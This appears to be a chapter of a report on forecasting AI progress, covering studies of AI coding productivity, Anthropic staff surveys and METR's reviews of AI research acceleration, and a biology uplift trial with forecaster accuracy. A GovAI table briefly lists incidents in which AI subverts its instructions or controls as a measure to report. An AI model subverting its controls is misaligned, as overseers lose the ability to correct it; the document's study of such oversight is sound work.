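In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

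AI accounts for only part of that increase. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, adjusting for anything that affected everyone at the company in the same month. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with further use, so a trial lasting a few weeks might have found only the initial rise.

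Even the 1.46 estimate is observational. The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.14 and 1.18 on average, and neither result is clearly distinguishable from no effect. He and his colleagues think these estimates are too low, because the methods count the steep company-wide rise in output in early 2026 as an effect of the time period rather than of AI. They are confident that AI increased output, but not about how much.

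A count may also stop measuring what it used to once managers make it a target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that the developers did not reach their target by splitting their work into more pull requests. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the gain. However, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while AI tools reviewed most of them. The company reversed changes no more often than before, but that measure would miss slower damage, such as code that is harder to maintain.

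The company was close to ideal for AI, with no limits on use and plenty of new code, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. Output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This difference helps to explain the results of METR's first trial, in which developers worked on projects that were about ten years old on average.

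### From more code to more software

Developers can open more pull requests without finishing more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed over 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of AI tools. It matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because people who don't appear to use AI now may be using it privately. Commits rose by 40% with code-completion tools, by 140% when developers also used agents that work alongside them, and by 180% when they added autonomous agents. The number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

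The 180% and 30% figures don't cover quite the same tools. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary for MIT's business school, that the researchers did not calculate the effect of autonomous agents on releases, because those agents can't release software directly. For the same tools, the increase is still much smaller for releases (30%) than for commits (140%).

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by bottlenecks. People still have to review, test and release the code, and AI's output is a poor substitute for that effort. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when it can't be replaced at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. If code and human effort have equal weight (an illustrative assumption) and human effort stays fixed, multiplying the amount of code by c multiplies output by:

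(½ × c⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Twice as much code raises output by 21%, and either ten times as much or an unlimited amount raises it by about 26%. A forecaster who expects finished software to grow in line with commits is assuming that these bottlenecks will disappear. They may loosen as AI takes over more of the reviewing, but a forecast that relies on this needs separate evidence for it.

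A separate study by Chen and Stratton at Harvard found a similar pattern. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, it covers over 700,000 employees at more than 700 companies. After companies introduced coding agents, they produced 30% more code and 23% more pull requests, but didn't complete significantly more of the tasks and features in their planning systems. The time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%. The opening summary of TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* mistakenly gives 49% as the rise in reviewers' comments. Later, the article correctly gives 49% as the rise in review time and 35% as the rise in comments.

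Demirer and colleagues also looked at what happens after release. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data leave out software that companies build for themselves, so they can't show whether companies are building more of it or whether it has become more useful.

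### Matching the source to the forecast

| Subject of the forecast | Where to start | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for particular tasks | A randomized trial | Too low if people withhold tasks |
| Amount of code to review | Pull requests | Too high if taken from a company that suits AI unusually well |
| Software that reaches users | Releases and downloads | Misses software for internal use |
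| Value of a person's work | Survey questions about value | Probably too high |
| Demand for AI tools | Surveys, and spending where available | People may overstate what they would pay |

Using the wrong row can change a forecast several times over. Suppose a company whose developers don't yet use AI merges 2,000 pull requests a month and wants to know how many reviewers it will need. It would plan for 6,000 pull requests a month using the survey's speed gain, but about 2,900 using He and colleagues' main estimate, which comes from a company where AI did unusually well. To forecast how many more products it will release, the 30% from GitHub is a better starting point than either.

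METR's second trial probably understates how much AI reduces the time needed for programming work, and METR's survey probably overstates it, so a forecaster can use the two results as rough lower and upper limits. New recruits in the trial took 4% less time, a speed-up of 1.04 times, while the survey's median is 3 times. That is a wide range for early 2026, and the gain in pull requests falls inside it. To narrow it, a forecaster could look for a trial whose participants can't choose their tasks.

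If the question is how many programmers will pay for AI tools, their beliefs matter more than the measured effect. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, though METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied so much. It is more convincing that 69% of the developers in the first trial kept using Cursor afterward, even though AI had slowed them down on average. Some said that working with it took less effort.

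## Company staff as sources on their own models

METR's trials showed that programmers misjudge how much AI speeds them up. AI companies still rely on their employees' judgement, including about whether a new model could replace some of them. Outside forecasters want these judgements too, because staff use models months before the public does and can check records that outsiders can't see. Anthropic has asked its staff about Claude several times in different ways, and METR has examined some of the results.

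### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It used AI research as an early proxy for other fields. If the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, it presumably couldn't automate weapons research either. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be conclusive, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

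Anthropic shared the questions privately with METR, which reported its findings in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act). Five of the 16 employees initially chose an answer above the lowest. Anthropic messaged those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

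The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 0.1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. Even if all 16 ticked it, their average probability could be anywhere from zero to just under 50%, so their answers can't establish that a risk is very low. Nor can anyone score the forecasts once the three months are over, because the answers don't show what probability each employee had in mind.

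The survey's wording may also have pushed answers down. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that it was "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4", a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards. The table containing the key question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees could easily guess which answer the company expected.

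Following up only the high answers biases the count even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose 20 out of 100 employees really think the model could do the job, and one in ten people on each side misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. The survey then counts 18 + 8 = 26. If the company talks to those 26 and corrects the mistakes, the count falls to 18, whereas talking to everyone would bring it to 20. The one-sided check still improves the count here, as it would with these error rates whenever fewer than a third of people hold the view. But it can only lower the count, because only people who gave high answers get a chance to reconsider. METR also worried that people might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the conversations, and found no sign of strong pressure in them.

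One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them with the rest. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one didn't answer. METR called this a significant problem in its original review, then left it out of an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

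Sixteen people is also a small sample. If a tenth of Anthropic's researchers thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them 19% of the time. METR considered this a minor weakness, like the framing and the follow-up. It was more concerned about the width of the lowest band and about whether staff can judge what a model can do at all, especially the limits of a model they haven't used for long.

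A better survey would still have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. An AI that ran every experiment while people chose the research direction couldn't completely replace a researcher, but it could speed up AI progress enormously. Anthropic also hadn't explained why AI research would be automated before, say, research on biological weapons, though METR thought it probably would be.

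METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion anyway, but for other reasons. METR (2026), a summary of its original review, says that it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of use, there were no public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic couldn't have known in February what months of public use would reveal, and outsiders never get that evidence for a model that a company doesn't release.

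Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. The power to veto is still a problem for anyone who reads several such reviews, because the harshest may be missing. In this case, METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people could have noticed if no review appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

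### Staff estimates from 1.5 to 12 times

Anthropic has also asked its employees how much Claude helps them. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Anthropic (2025) reports that they used Claude in 59% of their work and put their average productivity gain at 50%. They recalled figures of 28% and 20% for a year earlier.

About half of the respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* answered posts on Slack. The others were among 207 people whom the researchers had messaged directly, 31% of whom replied. People with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to respond. The first item in the survey is the respondent's name, so employees were not anonymous when they told their employer how useful its main product was. Anthropic acknowledges that this may have inflated the answers.

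Staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done otherwise. Claude-assisted work was 59% of their total, so this additional work was about 16% of everything they did (0.27 × 0.59). If these percentages refer to output and the additional work was worth nothing, the gain falls from 50% to about 26% (1.5 × 0.84 = 1.26). The additional work was presumably worth something, so the gain is better treated as a range from about 26% to 50%.

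Anthropic compared the answers with its own records. Merged pull requests per engineer had risen by 67% when its engineers adopted Claude Code. In a sample of 200,000 transcripts, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input averaged 9.8 in February 2025 and 21.2 in August. These records don't depend on anyone's memory, and they are good evidence that staff were delegating more. They are weaker evidence of productivity, because the number of pull requests can grow much faster than the amount of finished software.

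Later polls gave far higher numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2026 the median respondent among 130 research staff said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, as they would have without AI. The twelvefold gain that METR treated as very weak evidence comes from October's informal Slack polls of people using the best internal model. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before.

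| Poll | Respondents | Reported output compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 times (average) |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff | 4 times (median) |
| October 2026 | Users of the best internal model | About 12 times (average) |

Fitting a growth rate to this table would be a mistake because the groups, the questions and the averaging method all changed, and the last poll covers only people who were using the newest model. Infobae reports that METR distrusted the Slack answers because staff had put little effort into them and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold, and says many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question's subtleties.

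### What a true fourfold gain would imply

Anthropic first published the fourfold productivity figure in the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, objects that the figure can mean very different things. It considers a demanding interpretation called serial labour acceleration, under which Anthropic would be equally happy with its AI or with no AI and employees who did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. This is a much stronger claim than saying last week's tasks would have taken four times as long by hand. Anthropic has since explained that it asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on regardless. This removes some of the ambiguity, but producing more on a project still isn't the same as doing the whole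 job faster.

Redwood worked out what the demanding interpretation would mean for AI progress. If staff work L times as fast and the compute available for experiments doesn't change, research speeds up by a factor of about L^0.55, because researchers still have to wait for experiments. With L = 4, that is about 2.15. Redwood attributes two-thirds of AI progress to such research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall:

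speed-up of AI progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

If L = 4, AI progress is about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration". Redwood's author wrote that believing this figure would cut their median forecast for a fully automated coder from 4 years away to 1.3 years. They guessed that L was about 1.55, which implies that AI progress was 1.2 times as fast.

The exponent matters as much as the survey answer. Redwood considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible:

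| Exponent | L = 1.55 | L = 4 | L = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.55 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

A calculation in Anthropic's system card partly answers Redwood's alarm. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40 times, roughly ten times what Anthropic observed. Redwood was very sceptical and put the required uplift at around 5 times. In Redwood's formula, Anthropic's estimate would be right if the exponent were about 0.25, meaning that compute limits research even more than Redwood's lowest value assumes. Anthropic didn't publish a model that would let others check its estimate. As Redwood acknowledges, Anthropic may also have meant that staff would have to report an uplift of 40 times in a survey that mostly captures impressions.

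These estimates can now be compared with a measurement by METR, which found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, though very uncertainly, which implies that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.55, L would have to be about 3.8 to produce that speedup, well below the 12 that staff reported. With an exponent of 0.3, it would have to be 11.5, and the staff's figure looks about right. The comparison is loose because staff already had some help from AI during METR's baseline period, but it suggests that a better estimate of how much research depends on compute would be more useful than another poll.

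### Counting the work that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a measure of how much of its AI research Claude was doing, based on Slack messages and other internal documents instead of opinions. The company rated the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI collaborates under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

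These figures don't depend on how productive anyone feels, but a share can rise for more than one reason. If the index counts tasks, Claude could reach 26% by taking over 26 of every 100 tasks that people used to lead, or by leading 35 new tasks while people still lead the original 100 (35 / 135 = 26%). The effect on the speed of progress would be very different in the two cases. Redwood had already warned that the fraction of work done by AI is hard to convert into a gain in speed.

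The ratings are another weak point. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A forecaster using the index should ask whether the same model produced the ratings for both months, and how often human raters agreed with it.

### What insiders see and what they can tell

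The main reason to use insiders as sources is that they know about unreleased models, as METR's latest investigation shows. From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic let METR interview staff and see data on training, compute and unreleased models. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated the acceleration of AI progress at 1.7 times. METR's estimate, which includes models that Anthropic hadn't released, was 1.9 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi notes that the Opus 5.5 system card had estimated at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier. He argues that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

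Getting evidence out of a company is difficult. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and listed the types of evidence affected, but readers have to take much of its judgement on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. This is a serious argument for confidentiality, but a company could use it to withhold almost anything inconvenient, so outsiders need someone they trust to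 see the unredacted evidence.

A private review can reveal whether the public version is misleading. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it isn't completely independent either, because it depends on companies for access and uses the free tokens they provide.

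Company staff can have reasons to understate what their models can do as well as to exaggerate it. When Anthropic asked employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, a low answer spared the company stricter safeguards. High answers to its question about how much Claude helps made the product look good, and by November the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Employees who want governments to take the risks seriously have a reason to give high answers to both questions. A forecaster should therefore work out which answer would suit the person in each case, rather than assume that company staff exaggerate.

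Colleagues also share beliefs, as the split between company staff and academics in the interview studies suggests. They work with the same model, read the same internal messages and joined a company that expects AI to advance quickly, so their errors are probably correlated even if they all answer honestly.

### Improving the survey and checking it elsewhere

METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and a description of how long each person had used the model. It also asked for an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or a box for entering any percentage. A neutral title could be "Survey on Claude and research work", and the key question could be "What is the probability that by 1 June this model, with modest new tools, could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher here?" Staff would need the same written description of the job so that nobody has to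 guess the threshold.

If some answers look confused, the company should send the same clarifying question to everyone, or to a random selection of respondents that includes some who gave low answers. It should publish the original answers alongside the revised ones and count a missing answer as missing. When the forecast date arrives, it can score the probabilities to find out which employees are worth asking again.

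Redwood proposes that a third party run such surveys in the same way at every AI company, which would also let staff answer without their employer seeing their names. Redwood would prefer respondents who have thought hard about the definitions over an unbiased sample of staff. That makes sense for estimating a subtle quantity like serial labour acceleration, but these respondents may share a particular view of AI's future. Asking a random sample of staff the same question would show how far the two groups' answers differ.

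Former employees can speak more freely about a company's interests, though they may still owe it confidentiality. They are also a selected group, since people who leave in protest are likely to be more worried than those who stay, though people who leave for a better offer may not be. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Former employees' knowledge of the models also goes out of date within months.

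Staff at a rival firm can try the released model on their own research, but they may prefer an unflattering result. Asking employees of both firms the same question about both models is more useful. If each group rates its own model higher, the difference gives some idea of the bias.

The most valuable checks use records the company doesn't control, such as outside test results and what customers manage to do with the model. These records convinced METR about Opus 4.6, but they are still scarce for automated research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Separately from METR's investigation, Anthropic now plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'.

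*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes other measures and suggests who could collect them. The paper comes from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

| Measure | Who could track or help to track it |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Companies |
| Randomized trials comparing people and AI | Companies, with much more effort |
| Staff surveys on productivity | Companies, using surveys designed by third parties |
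| How researchers divide their time | Companies, using third parties' time-tracking software |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments |
| Incidents in which AI subverts its instructions or controls | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments |
| Retrospective checks on how well oversight worked | Companies |
| Lists of what AI systems have permission to do | Companies |
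| Number of researchers | Companies, or third parties using public sources |
| How compute is divided between uses | Companies, governments, or third parties using public sources |
| Capital's share of research spending | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments |

For a forecast of how far research has been automated, the last three measures complement a staff survey well because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the model. If AI is replacing researchers' labour, a company should need fewer people for a given amount of research and spend more on compute relative to labour. A change in any one measure could have another cause, such as a rise in chip prices or a hiring freeze, so Chan and colleagues recommend using several together. If staff report a twelvefold gain but their company keeps hiring researchers as fast as before and their time sheets hardly change, the forecaster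 should ask what the staff thought they were estimating before putting the number into a model.

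## A laboratory trial that tested which forecasters to ask

Employees of AI companies know their own models, but answering a question about AI and biology also requires knowledge of laboratories. A forecaster could ask virologists, biosecurity experts (who study biological threats) or superforecasters, but can rarely check which group gives the best answers, because most forecasts of AI risk concern events that haven't happened. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked all three groups to predict the result of a laboratory trial before anyone knew it.

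### What 153 novices managed

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran to find out whether AI helps beginners do practical laboratory work. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave each of them four hours of training in using AI. It then randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

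Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete standard tasks in molecular biology. They got safety training but weren't taught how to do the tasks. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which are a proxy for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

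Five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The difference is not statistically significant. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people had succeeded with AI, that group would have been ahead.

The trial therefore leaves the size of AI's effect very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The group with AI did better, though, on four of five individual tasks and on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added that analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

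### What the three groups predicted

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the predictions of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
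| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters' medians were closest to the trial's results, followed by the biosecurity experts' and then the virologists', but none of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was between the virologists and everyone else on the success rate with AI (p = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples. They also ranked the forecasters by accuracy on 12 questions about the trial, and the top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If all three groups were equally good, the chance of finding no virologist in the top 15 would be about 1.5%. This is suggestive, although the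 cut-off at 15 is arbitrary and all 12 questions concern the same trial.

The virologists did worse than the superforecasters mainly because they overestimated how many beginners would succeed. Five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true success rate of roughly 2% to 15%, a range that includes the superforecasters' 8% but is far below the virologists' 30%. The trial can't show which group was right about how much AI helps, because its confidence interval includes both a doubling and an increase of a third. The ratio implied by the virologists' medians, 1.3, matches the pooled estimate for the core tasks.

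Estimating each task separately might have helped the virologists. For 30% of novices to complete all three tasks, at least 30% have to complete each one. Without AI, 55% completed the easiest core task, but only 18% and 12% completed the other two. With separate estimates, the virologists might have noticed that 30% overall was too high, or at least shown which task they had misjudged.

The trial's designers made a similar mistake, even though they had consulted experts and run pilot tests. They assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and calculated that 75 people per group would give them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The superforecasters and virologists expected smaller gains, so the same calculation requires about 280 people per group with the superforecasters' medians and about 390 with the virologists'. Either set of forecasts would have shown the designers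 that their trial was too small. If AI had really raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the increase.

### A test score that arrived years early

An earlier study by the same institute found the opposite error. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. One question was when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers solving practical problems in virology experiments. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped write the test's 322 multiple-choice questions.

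The median respondent expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the researchers had five teams of virologists take the test and compared o3 with the best team. It adds that AI had probably also reached a second level, on long written questions about biological threats. Most experts had expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

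The generalists didn't foresee this either, so asking a different group would not have solved the problem. A forecaster with access to the test questions could have solved it by running the latest models on them.

### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

Experts underestimated AI's test score and then overestimated its practical help, so their errors had no consistent direction. In the test, a model answered questions that virologists had written in technical language, while in the trial, a beginner had to think of the right question, judge whether the answer was any good and then carry it out by hand.

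A model's knowledge can go unused at each of those steps. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI rated it above any single model. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine. But those who used AI more were not significantly more likely to complete the easiest core task, so heavier use alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

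The test also compared AI with virologists, while the trial compared people using AI and the internet with people using the internet alone. A model can outscore virologists on the test and still add little for a beginner who can already find a good video but lacks practice.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The forecasters were in much the same position as the participants without AI. They also answered months after o3 had beaten the virologists, and that score may have led some of them to expect more practical help from AI. If so, the second error was partly an overcorrection for the first, though the surveys can't confirm this.

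METR (2026), a post by one of the trial's co-authors, warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world. They could underestimate it because users may get better at working with AI and other companies may build tools around the models. This trial could also overestimate it, because Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which someone acting alone would have to obtain.

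The result also covers only models from mid-2025, and companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, plus over a year's work by a team of four. It proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies can run on every model. Until then, forecasters have to extrapolate from old results to newer models.

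Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to do this in a second survey, after they had seen the trial's result. The median prediction for the group with AI was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. For 2026, half of the answers were between 6% and 7.5%. That range measures only how much the forecasters disagreed after seeing each other's earlier predictions, so it doesn't show how uncertain the outcome is. Even if the true success rate were exactly 7%, chance would typically move the result in a group of 77 people by about 3 percentage points either way.

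### Experts and superforecasters in a larger tournament

One trial can't establish which group is generally more accurate. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a broader comparison. Its 172 questions, put to 169 domain experts and superforecasters, covered threats such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers are now known.

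Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The two groups nearly tied overall, but they differed on AI. Four questions concerned results that AI systems achieved sooner than most people expected, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given these outcomes a 9.7% probability and experts 24.6%. The superforecasters did better on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while their median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove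 carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

In all of these cases the superforecasters expected less change than the experts, which helped them when technology moved slowly but hurt them when AI moved fast. They also gave the lowest numbers in the laboratory trial, where the true numbers were low, so their good result there may come partly from a general habit of expecting little change. That habit would be a poor guide to the next AI benchmark. More trials, including some in which AI has a large effect, would help separate it from real skill.

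Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing one group over the other did, but the median still didn't outperform the extended trend.

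People's accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views of long-term risk, so a forecaster can't use the scores to decide whose estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 to believe.

### Reputation as a guide to accuracy

Without scores to go by, organisers tend to invite people whom others in the field respect. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether this works. They ran six workshops in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health, with 123 participants whose experience ranged from none to 50 years. Participants introduced themselves and then privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on factual questions about their field. In each workshop, they then answered five to ten questions whose answers the researchers knew.

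People agreed closely about who the experts were. Their self-ratings had a 0.85 correlation with the ratings their peers gave them, even though some had only heard each other speak for about a minute. People with more years of experience also tended to be rated higher. But the correlation between ratings and accuracy was weak and never statistically significant.

This doesn't prove that reputation is worthless. With about 20 people in a workshop, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.44 to be significant. In five of the six workshops, the more respected people were at least slightly more accurate by the end, and the average correlation across all six was about 0.2. That would mean reputation explains about 4% of the differences in accuracy. Every workshop included at least one person who was consistently accurate, but Burgman and colleagues could identify that person only by testing everyone.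 (An organiser can also use such test questions to decide how much weight each expert's estimates should get.)

Discussion was more useful than reputation. Participants saw one another's first answers, clarified the questions and exchanged evidence, then answered again in private. Average accuracy improved in all six workshops, and the group's average answer was usually at least as good as its most respected member's.

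Discussion doesn't always bring people's views closer. In the persuasion tournament, specialists and superforecasters argued for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. Burgman's participants could correct a misread question or a forgotten fact, but there are fewer facts that could settle an argument about a catastrophe decades away.

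### Which skill to ask each person for

A good estimate takes at least three skills: knowing the facts, knowing which facts matter, and turning them into probabilities. A virologist may be excellent at the first without being good at the third, and the trial's results are consistent with this.

**Facts should come from people who see them directly.** Burgman and colleagues point out that experience improves judgement where feedback is quick and clear, as in weather forecasting. A virologist gets such feedback on her own experiments, and perhaps on those of the students she supervises, but she hardly ever sees untrained people work alone for eight weeks. She can usefully be asked where beginners usually go wrong, or how many of her last ten students completed a procedure at the first attempt, but her guess at the share of unsupervised novices who will succeed is much less valuable. The best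 source on what a model can do is someone who has tested the current version.

**Finding out which facts matter requires asking people who disagree.** There is little evidence on who is good at this, but a pilot study shows a useful method. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When the respondents assumed that AI could outperform people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so evidence about such projects could resolve most of the disagreement. But assuming that progress did speed up threefold hardly narrowed their disagreement about extreme effects on society. The experts' medians for four such events were all above 18%, while the superforecasters'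 were all below 0.5%. In their written reasons, the experts generally took a threefold speed-up to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split.

An interviewer who asks experts what would change their estimates should check the answers later, because people may not react as they predicted. In the 2025 biology study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. o3 then did so. Yet Parry and colleagues' 77 respondents later gave a median of 0.3% again for a similar event in 2028. The two panels differed, so this doesn't show that any expert failed to update as predicted. But a forecaster who had raised the estimate fivefold as soon as o3 passed the test would have been far above the second panel's median.

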